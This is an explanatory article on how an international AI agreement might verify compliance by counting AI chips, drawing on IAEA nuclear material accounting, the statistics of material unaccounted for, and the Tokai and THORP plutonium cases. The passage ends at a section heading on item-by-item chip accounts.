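# Accounting for AI chip stockpiles and the nuclear concept of material unaccounted for

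## Why an AI agreement would count chips, and how nuclear inspectors count material

AI chip accounting is a proposed way to check whether countries are complying with an agreement to restrain advanced artificial intelligence. Each country would record how many AI chips it holds and where they are, and inspectors would compare those records with the chips they find. The method is modeled on nuclear safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares countries' records of uranium and plutonium with its own inspectors' measurements. In plants that handle loose nuclear material, the two figures seldom match exactly, and inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for". Chip records and chip counts would sometimes differ too, for reasons such as clerical error, smuggling, or a government hiding a secret AI program.

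### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training AI models (the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers) and running them afterwards. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200 and Google's TPUs. Engineers can tell such chips from phone processors by their large high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked close to the processor, and by their circuits for multiplying matrices. However, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they fall back on the total computing power of a group of chips.

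That takes a common unit, since two warehouses can hold the same number of chips and very different amounts of computing power. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues define it through a rating called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step consists of two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. A chip with a TPP of 31,680 counts as two H100-equivalents.

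The unit measures only the speed of arithmetic. It leaves out memory, which also matters for training, though less in Scher and colleagues' judgement. It rates what a chip could do, regardless of how its owner is using it. A useful account needs one column for the number of chips, because inspectors count objects with serial numbers, and another for computing power, because that is what worries a rival government. A hundred missing chips of an old type and a hundred of the newest would have the same entry in the first column but different entries in the second.

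### Why proposals fix on chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and six include tracking of chip production.

An agreement would count chips partly because the alternatives are worse. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone can copy them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes the positive case for counting chips. The most capable AI needs enormous computing power, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The machines fill data centres that outsiders can find. Governments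 can deny people access to the machines, and engineers can measure them. The chips are also expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and developers need thousands of such chips to train a leading model.

AI chips come from very few firms. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN brief, and it also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip before it reached a buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

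China is trying to reduce this concentration. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they could buy under licence, while they tried to build their own. Bessent, an interested party, thought they were "probably many years behind". If they catch up, more of the world's chips will be made in China, one of the two countries that most need to convince each other.

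Factory monitoring also does not cover chips that owners already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Ownership is much easier to trace than location. Epoch could name the company that owned 15.7 million of the chips, but the data centres it had identified housed only 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large sites. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips must be counted even if new production soon far exceeds them, because what matters is whether enough chips remain unmonitored to train a dangerous system.

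A more basic objection is that chips are a proxy for ability, and the proxy becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so an unmonitored cluster that is harmless now may not be harmless later. To address this, they propose restrictions on AI research, which are much more contentious than counting hardware. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that newer "reasoning" models can gain abilities by computing longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley still defends monitoring training compute for now, as a source of warning.

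### A draft agreement with a chip register

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that illustrates what chip accounting would involve. MIRI is a research organisation that thinks superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is likely to cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a set amount of computation. The chip provisions are meant to make it possible to check compliance with that ban.

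Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country would find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, place it in a facility open to monitoring, and give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The country would update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, and wait for approval before moving the chips. Broken chips would still count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and a plant that nobody could monitor would have to stop making them. At the declared sites, inspectors, cameras and power measurements would help establish what the chips were doing.

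Together, these rules create a stock account. The first register is the opening stock. New chips and incoming transfers are added to it, and outgoing transfers and certified destructions are subtracted. The result is the book inventory, and the inspectors' count is the physical inventory.

The count is incomplete by design, because groups of chips at or below 16 H100-equivalents may stay outside the declared sites, provided nobody pools them or uses them for banned training. Scher and colleagues do not expect many such chips, but a chip missing from the register may be lawfully absent. The opening figure is also weak because it comes from the country under inspection. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They consider it a significant challenge to establish justified confidence that no party is running a secret project on undeclared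 chips, so they add intelligence gathering and short-notice "challenge" inspections to the register. They call their own numbers guesses and say that political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The legal basis of the nuclear system is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It requires each party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA describes safeguards as technical measures through which it independently verifies that nobody is misusing nuclear facilities or diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses.

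Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard type for countries without nuclear weapons, a state first declares the type and quantity of its nuclear material in an initial report, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. According to NNSA's *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US nuclear security agency, the state then keeps this account current by reporting transfers between material balance areas, which are places with a defined boundary where operators record everything that enters, leaves and remains. The state also gives advance notice of larger imports and exports, and describes the purpose, capacity and layout of its facilities.

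The IAEA then makes its own measurements and compares them with the state's figures. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International calls this material accountancy the agency's basic verification measure, with containment and surveillance (such as seals and cameras) as important complements. A seal on a container lets an inspector rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it.

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the figures for the declared material are accurate, and complete, meaning that the state has declared everything it should have. Measuring the material in a declared store can show whether the declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because inspectors would not visit a store the state never mentioned. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, addresses this weakness by widening inspectors' access. According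 to the IAEA, it covers every part of a state's nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and gives inspectors short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 175 of them. The other 15 had an old form of agreement for countries with little nuclear material, which limits inspections so much that the agency no longer thinks it can draw a credible conclusion. An inspectorate for chips would also need to be free to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

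Two differences weaken the comparison. First, nuclear material can be detected at borders by its radiation, but AI chips have no such signature, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so smuggled chips are harder to detect. Second, the NPT requires comprehensive safeguards only for countries without nuclear weapons, which excludes the United States and China. A chip account like the one MIRI proposes would therefore subject the two strongest AI powers to scrutiny that the treaty does not require of either.

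### What another country may conclude

Suppose a country's records list 100,000 AI chips and inspectors count 98,000. The chip gap, which is the recorded number minus the counted number, is 2,000. A clerk may have entered one shipment twice, or a company may have scrapped dead hardware without waiting for a certificate. An employee may also have sold the chips to a smuggler, or a ministry may have moved them to a secret site. The gap is the same in every case, so another government has to judge what it can reasonably infer from it.

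A gap in a country's chip count is evidence of a secret program to the extent that the gap is more likely with such a program than without one. A gap of 2,000 chips is weak evidence if countries with nothing to hide routinely lose that many to resale and bad records, and much stronger evidence if they almost never do. Nuclear inspectors can partly solve the same problem for nuclear material, because they can calculate how large a discrepancy measurement error alone should produce and have rules for how much to tolerate. Chips are separate objects, so a perfect count checked against perfect records should leave no gap. This makes a chip gap harder to excuse, but it also means that inspectors can't use measurement theory to estimate how large an innocent gap would be.

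The reverse case is worse for inspectors. If a country owns 120,000 chips, declares 100,000 and shows inspectors all 100,000, its chip gap is zero. The declaration is correct but incomplete, and only outside evidence, such as manufacturers' sales records, could expose the other 20,000.

Even good evidence would leave some doubt, and how much doubt to accept is a political choice. Daley's example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the governments, not the seismologists, chose these figures, based on how much uncertainty they would accept. Inspections also created opportunities for spying, and Daley expects the same of chip monitoring, since detailed inventories could reveal how quickly a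 state can mobilise computing power and which sites serve its security agencies. A government might therefore resist a recount for reasons unrelated to cheating.

### The position in December 2026

No international AI agreement with chip accounting is in force. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Neither commitment, as reported, involves counting chips, and AI chips and export controls were among the disputes left unresolved by the November meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). *US-China Verification of Frontier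 AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides still need research and testing.

The limited evidence about missing chips comes mostly from enforcement of US export controls, which bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Prosecutors in New York unsealed charges on 8 December 2026 against three people over an alleged conspiracy to divert servers containing Nvidia technology to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The prosecutors allege that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, and its customers. Cases like this show how chips can leave their declared route, but they are a poor guide to how many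 do, because they include only the schemes that investigators found. They also don't show that China broke a promise, because China has not declared its chips for anyone to check.

Export controls also face a problem that counting chips would not detect. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, every chip can be at its recorded location, so an inspector would find none missing. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it describes the risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal"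 (quoted in Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

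## Nuclear material unaccounted for and how much of it is tolerated

Measurement error alone leaves some material unaccounted for at a plant that handles loose plutonium or uranium. The error grows with the size of the plant, and at the largest plutonium plants it amounts to enough material for many bombs.

The problem arises with bulk material, meaning liquids, gases, powders and pellets too numerous to label. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) treats any gap in the count of separate, identifiable items as a sign of a problem that inspectors should investigate.

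### The material balance

Operators calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) separately for each material balance area, over the period between two stock-takes, which is usually a year:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the book inventory, and the closing stock is the physical inventory. A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. If it starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg, its books should show 600 kg. A stock-take that finds 560 kg gives a MUF of 40 kg, and one that finds 620 kg gives a MUF of −20 kg, an apparent gain. Reprocessing does not create plutonium, so a gain means that an instrument gave a wrong reading, someone made a mistake in the records, or material stuck in the equipment from an earlier period has come loose.

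The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares nuclear material accounting to financial accounting and stock control, but warns of vast differences. One is that nobody can measure the plutonium dissolved in a tank as exactly as a cashier can count the money in a till.

### Why an honest plant has a gap

To find out how much plutonium a tank contains, the operator measures the volume of liquid, takes a sample and has a laboratory analyse it. Each step has some error. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that the working conditions increase this error, because much of the liquid is so radioactive that staff handle it remotely behind thick shielding, and because its chemistry changes many times as it moves through the plant.

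Random errors partly cancel over many measurements. Systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, push every reading the same way, so taking more measurements doesn't reduce them. Suppose the 8,000 kg arrives in 100 batches of 80 kg and the operator measures each batch to within 1%, or 0.8 kg. If the errors are random and independent, the total is uncertain by 8 kg (0.8 × √100). If every batch is off by 0.8 kg in the same direction, the total is wrong by 80 kg.

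Some plutonium also stays in the equipment as powder that sticks to surfaces and lodges in cracks, corners and pores. Engineers call this residue holdup. According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), holdup can build up for years, and the operator may have to dismantle and clean the equipment to learn how much there is.

More plutonium leaves in waste and scrap that is hard to measure, such as sludge or the chopped-up metal tubes that held the fuel. According to its glossary, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% when an operator closes a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, 4% at a scrap store and 25% at a waste store.

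Discrepancies also arise between sites. If one plant ships a drum listed at 100 kg and the next plant measures 95 kg, the 5 kg is a shipper-receiver difference. Accountants record it separately from MUF, but if the second plant had copied the shipper's figure into its books, the missing 5 kg would have appeared later as MUF. These differences can be large at reprocessing plants, because the figure for plutonium arriving in used fuel is an estimate until the plant dissolves the fuel and measures it.

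### Why a zero does not prove honesty

Measurement errors can hide a theft. If someone removes 40 kg and the instruments happen to read 40 kg too high, MUF is zero.

A dishonest operator can falsify the declared stock rather than rely on chance. In the example above, the operator could remove 40 kg from the closing stock of 600 kg and still declare 600 kg, so the declared MUF would be zero. Inspectors could discover the fraud only by measuring the containers themselves, finding 560 kg and calculating their own balance. The IAEA calls this method "diversion into D", where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors'.

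In "diversion into MUF", by contrast, the operator falsifies nothing. The stolen material appears in the accounts as part of MUF, and the operator counts on inspectors to blame measurement error. An operator can also reduce MUF by overstating how much plutonium was discarded as waste, if nobody checks the waste. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" and watches them for odd trends. A bulk plant that reported a MUF of exactly zero year after year would deserve attention for that reason alone, because real measurements vary.

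Even an honest zero covers only declared material, and leaves open the possibility of a secret plant elsewhere.

### How much, and how soon

The standard safeguards agreement states the aim of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA has had to define "significant" and "timely" numerically.

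A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment, which needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb. These figures allow for unavoidable losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the amount in a finished weapon.

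How soon the IAEA aims to detect a loss depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and similar compounds, and one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel. It assumes the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the resulting goals as detecting the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA may relax these goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

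A yearly stock-take cannot meet a one-month detection goal, so inspectors also check during the year for sudden large removals. For gradual theft, the goal is to detect it within a year of its start, according to Kuperman and colleagues.

### Sigma-MUF and the alarm

To judge whether a gap is too large to be innocent, analysts calculate sigma-MUF, the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. They estimate the error in each of the four terms of the balance and combine them. For independent errors the rule is:

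sigma-MUF = √(a² + b² + c² + d²)

Here a, b, c and d are the standard deviations of the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock. If nothing is missing, MUF should fall within two sigma of zero about 95% of the time and within three sigma 99.7% of the time. The IAEA traditionally sets its limits at two or three sigma. A MUF outside them is statistically significant, so inspectors need an explanation other than ordinary error.

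The tolerated limit is therefore a multiple of sigma rather than a fixed number of kilograms. This gives a dishonest operator a reason to measure badly, since a larger sigma hides a larger theft. To discourage this, the IAEA compares each plant's sigma-MUF with the uncertainty it expects for that type of plant. It also needs good data on measurement errors, which for a long time it often lacked. The Office of Technology Assessment found that inspectors had rarely had firm grounds to challenge an operator's figures.

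Any alarm level involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed losses. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing is missing, and the detection probability is the probability of an alarm when a given amount is missing. According to Kuperman and colleagues, an IAEA advisory group recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%.

The 95% detection probability and 5% false-alarm rate determine how small a loss the method can reliably detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations (sigma) of the measurement error above zero, because a normally distributed error exceeds that level one time in twenty. A loss of exactly 1.645 sigma would set off the alarm only half the time, since the measurement error is as likely to reduce the apparent loss as to increase it. To set off the alarm 95% of the time,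 the loss must be another 1.645 sigma larger, for a total of 3.29 sigma, usually rounded to 3.3.

### A plant handling 8 tonnes a year

*The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (Johnson 2009) applies the 1% uncertainty to Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, where Johnson had headed the IAEA's safeguards project. The plant's planned capacity is 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel is plutonium, or 8,000 kg a year, so a 1% uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

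So sigma-MUF is 80 kg, the alarm sits at about 132 kg, and the loss that inspectors would catch 95% of the time is 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg. That is 33 significant quantities. Smaller losses have a much lower chance of setting off the alarm:

| Plutonium missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

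The second row shows that if someone stole 8 kg of plutonium, enough for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to 6%. An alarm at this plant would therefore be almost no evidence of a theft that size. It would be strong evidence that someone had taken 264 kg, because an alarm is 19 times as likely after a loss that large as in a year with no theft. The 40 kg gap in the earlier example would mean very little here, because a plant with a sigma of 80 kg would show a gap at least that large in about three years out of ten even if nothing were stolen.

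Changing the alarm level does not fix the method. Lyman argues that the public accepted more false alarms at airports after the attacks of September 2001, and that inspectors should likewise accept more in order to catch more thefts. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. Accepting more false alarms would also barely improve detection of a theft of one significant quantity (8 kg). If inspectors raised the alarm whenever MUF was above zero, they would raise it in half of all years without a theft and in 54% of years with a theft of that size. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1%, which the IAEA's glossary gives as an example of a suitably small value, would raise the smallest loss they could reliably detect to about 318 kg.

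Other published figures for an 800-tonne plant differ mainly because of the assumed plutonium content of the fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed 0.8%, which gives a sigma of 64 kg and a detectable loss of 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities.

A sigma of 80 kg describes the scatter of an honest plant's results, some of which will be gains. The worry is that a real loss could go unnoticed within that scatter, but the figure is easy to misread as a forecast that 80 kg will disappear. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*, from a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, concerns a proposed nuclear trade agreement with Japan. It quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's worry that 200 to 300 kg of plutonium "could remain unaccounted for each year", and it predicts that enough would go unaccounted for over the life of the agreement to build hundreds of bombs.

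The problem is much smaller at small plants. CNIC's *Data*, a note on Japan's plutonium stocks, records that the country's older reprocessing plant at Tokai separated 259 kg in 2004. One percent of that is 2.6 kg, and 3.3 times 2.6 kg is 8.5 kg, which is very close to one significant quantity, so Tokai nearly meets the goal. With the same instruments and statistics, a plant handling 8 tonnes misses it by a factor of 33. CNIC adds that annual gaps below 8 kg could still add up to more than 8 kg, which is why the IAEA also tracks the cumulative total.

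### More frequent balances

An obvious remedy is to close the balance more often. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a month than in a year, so a 1% error in measuring the flow amounts to less plutonium. The third column of the table below shows the loss that inspectors would catch 95% of the time if flow measurement were the only source of error.

| Balance closed every | Plutonium handled | Detectable loss, flow errors only | Detectable loss with 600 kg in the plant |
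|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 264 kg | 265 kg |
| Month | 667 kg | 22 kg | 36 kg |
| Week | 154 kg | 5 kg | 28 kg |

If flow errors were the only errors, a weekly balance would detect the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. But each balance also needs an opening and a closing stock, and the error in measuring them does not shrink when the interval is shorter. The last column assumes that the plant always contains 600 kg of plutonium and that the operator measures it to within 1% each time, with independent errors. That amount is realistic, since the Office of Technology Assessment says that the stock in process at THORP, a large British plant, could approach 0.6 tonnes. Under these assumptions, going from yearly to monthly balances cuts the smallest detectable loss by a factor of seven. Going from monthly to weekly cuts it by only a fifth, to a level still above three significant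 quantities.

Better measurement of the stock would lower this floor. THORP's designers hoped to measure the plutonium in process to within about 2 kg. With errors of that size at the start and end of each week, the smallest detectable loss would be about 11 kg. The Office of Technology Assessment cautions that such figures were design targets that the plant might not meet.

An operator also cannot stop a large plant every week to count its material, because a full stock-take takes about a week, including preparation and cleaning out the equipment, according to Lyman. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by using instruments in the running plant, laboratory samples and computer estimates for vessels that nobody can measure directly, but those estimates add their own errors.

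Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives two or three false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, inspectors would have to set the weekly rate at about 0.1%, which would raise the reliably detectable loss from 3.3 sigma to about 4.7 sigma.

Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who removes 8 kg over a year takes about 150 grams a week, far too little to trigger a weekly alarm. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, and most of the errors in measuring the stock then cancel, because each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock. But systematic errors in measuring the flow accumulate along with the theft, and the yearly total is again uncertain by up to 80 kg.

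The best approach is to learn the plant's normal pattern of errors and look for departures from it. Inspectors record a series of values for material unaccounted for (MUF) during a trial period when they are confident that nobody is stealing material. They use these values to estimate the systematic error and correct later results for it. Statistical tests can then detect a drift too small to see in any single week. An operator planning a theft could undermine this method by adding and removing material at random during the trial period, so that large gaps later looked normal. The IAEA proposed to guard against this by comparing plants, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that there were very few large plants and that most had unique designs.

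Two studies from the mid-1980s, which the Office of Technology Assessment cites, estimated what these methods might achieve. One put the limit for a large plant at about 17 kg for a sudden loss and 24 kg for a gradual one. The other suggested 15 to 30 kg. These limits are roughly ten times better than that of a yearly balance, but still equal two to four significant quantities. Some specialists thought the limit for a sudden loss might be lowered to 8 kg.

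### Miller's argument

In 1990 Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large plants handling bulk plutonium. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, published his paper, and Lyman later explained its reasoning in a reassessment. One significant quantity is about 0.1% of the plutonium that passes through an 800-tonne plant in a year, while the measurement error is about 1%. Miller estimated that the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

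The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but people disagree about whether missing the goals means that safeguards have failed. Miller thought it did, because the goals were reasonable standards of performance. Meeting them would keep the system credible and push countries to keep accounts good enough to deter theft by their own staff. The IAEA's definition of its inspection goal gives Miller some support. The goal covers the activities inspectors need to carry out to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more, and an annual balance at a large plant cannot justify that conclusion on its own.

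For a time the IAEA also used a second, looser target. This "accountancy verification goal" was 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3% of the plant's yearly throughput, whichever was larger. For a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 264 kg, so it could meet the goal and still lose enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. The IAEA dropped the target from its revised criteria in 1991, which did not in itself make the measurements more accurate. Some observers saw the change as a move towards stricter standards, but Lyman suggests that it hid how poorly conventional accounting performed.

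Miller named three improvements that could change this conclusion: smaller measurement errors in the main process, weekly near-real-time balances, and better measurement of waste. Lyman in 2005, and Kuperman and colleagues in 2014, found too little progress on all three. Their main evidence on measurement error is that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was 1% in both 1990 and 2001. The 2022 glossary still gives 1%. But this is weak evidence that the instruments have not improved, because the figure is a benchmark the IAEA set in the 1970s for what plants could achieve in normal operation, not a measurement of current performance.

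Kuperman and colleagues report a better guide, Johnson's 2006 comment that even an overall uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8% at Rokkasho would leave the system far from the goal. At 0.7%, the detectable loss in an 8-tonne plant is about 185 kg, or 23 significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with a yearly balance would require an uncertainty of about 0.03%. Miller's conclusion about yearly balances therefore still holds even if the instruments have improved a good deal.

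### Seals, cameras and design checks

Defenders of safeguards reply that the calculation leaves out much of the system. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underestimates them. Even if a theft is small enough to fall within the measurement error of a material balance, the thief still has to get the plutonium out of the plant, past the shielding, seals and cameras.

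The difficulty of stealing 8 kg of plutonium depends on where in the process the theft takes place. Just after the fuel dissolves, the liquid contains about 2 grams of plutonium per litre, so a thief would need to take some 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive acid. The thief would also need pipes to carry it to a shielded place, and something to put back in the tank. Near the end of the process, 30 to 40 litres of concentrated liquid would be enough. Cameras watch the points where fuel arrives and where containers of finished plutonium leave, and inspectors seal containers they have already measured.

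Inspectors also study the plant's design and check it during construction, when they can still see the pipes, to try to rule out hidden routes by which plutonium could leave. This takes a lot of work because more than 1,000 pipes and lines pass through the shielding of a large plant. IAEA experts concede that they can never completely exclude a hidden feature.

Inspectors can also divide the work between accounting and surveillance. An operator who takes a large amount at once has to falsify the records by a large amount, so inspectors need a quick check but not a precise one. Detecting slow theft requires a precise check, but inspectors have more time to make it. The IAEA therefore concluded that no single check has to be both quick and highly precise.

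The reply is a good answer to the claim that stealing 200 kg would be easy, but a less convincing answer to Miller, because nobody can reliably measure the extra protection. The Office of Technology Assessment called the contribution of these measures important but very difficult to quantify. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, which is full of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. An inspector can reasonably believe that the chance of detecting a theft of enough material for one bomb is much higher than 6%, but cannot show that it is 95%.

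### What happened at Tokai

A factory at Tokai, Japan, began making reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides in 1988. Its operator, PNC, soon noticed plutonium sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. PNC and the US laboratory at Los Alamos built a system to measure the residue without taking the gloveboxes apart. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities.

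Holdup was a plausible explanation, but the measuring system had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, which is just over 10 kg on 69 kg. Even if holdup accounted for the whole gap, the measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity at 95% confidence. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, and PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the gap public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, recovered the material and replaced equipment at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the plutonium had been in the plant all along, though the remainder could still exceed one significant quantity. Lyman is an author of both detailed accounts of this episode, from 2005 and 2014, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

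Operators can also underestimate holdup. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, according to Kuperman and colleagues, workers cleaning out the plant had collected 22 kg, and the authorities expected as much as 39 kg in total.

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a different kind of gap. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged a cumulative shipper-receiver difference of 206 kg since the plant opened in 1977, nearly 3% of all the plutonium it was thought to have processed. A few months later the government accounted for most of it:

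| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded in liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium, another element | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The remaining 59 kg is a little under 1% of the lifetime total, about what the IAEA's expected uncertainty would allow, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. Lyman questions how Japan could have arrived at such exact figures for waste that is hard to measure. His objection is fair, because an operator looking for an innocent explanation could assign almost any amount to waste that nobody can check. Neither Lyman nor Kuperman and colleagues report evidence that anyone took plutonium from either Tokai plant. Kuperman and colleagues describe Japan as apparently cooperating in good faith, and say that the IAEA never accused it of restricting access to divert material.

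### The leak at THORP

At THORP, part of the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England, a feed pipe to one of the two tanks where the plant measured incoming material began to leak in 2004. By the time staff found the leak in spring 2005, 83.4 cubic metres of liquid had escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The figures are consistent, since they imply about 2.3 grams of plutonium per litre, close to the normal concentration at that stage.

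Although nothing was stolen, the leak tested whether the accounts would reveal a loss of almost 24 significant quantities. The plant's safeguards department did not notice an abnormal shipper-receiver difference until March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and staff confirmed the leak a month later. The accounts still revealed the problem before the safety systems did, because several of the leak detectors were not working.

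For comparison, a yearly balance at the 8-tonne plant described earlier would have had about a 77% chance of flagging a loss of 190 kg. Near-real-time accountancy should have been more likely to detect such a loss, and to detect it sooner. In 2001 British Nuclear Fuels, the operator, and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, had jointly declared it "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, the company said its accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. Lyman found no sign that Euratom's inspectors, who had access to the operator's accounts and ran their own statistical tests, noticed the loss any earlier. Their goal, like the IAEA's, was to detect a loss of 8 kg within a month.

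Critics often cite the leak alongside a separate Sellafield figure, a MUF of 29.6 kg of plutonium in an audit published in February 2005. Lyman's 2005 paper attributes this figure to Sellafield, while the 2014 paper attributes it to the site's mixed-oxide fuel plant. British Nuclear Fuels said the figure did not mean any material had left its plants. Without the sigma-MUF for the same area and period, readers cannot tell from the 29.6 kg whether the company was right.

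## Keeping accounts of chips item by item

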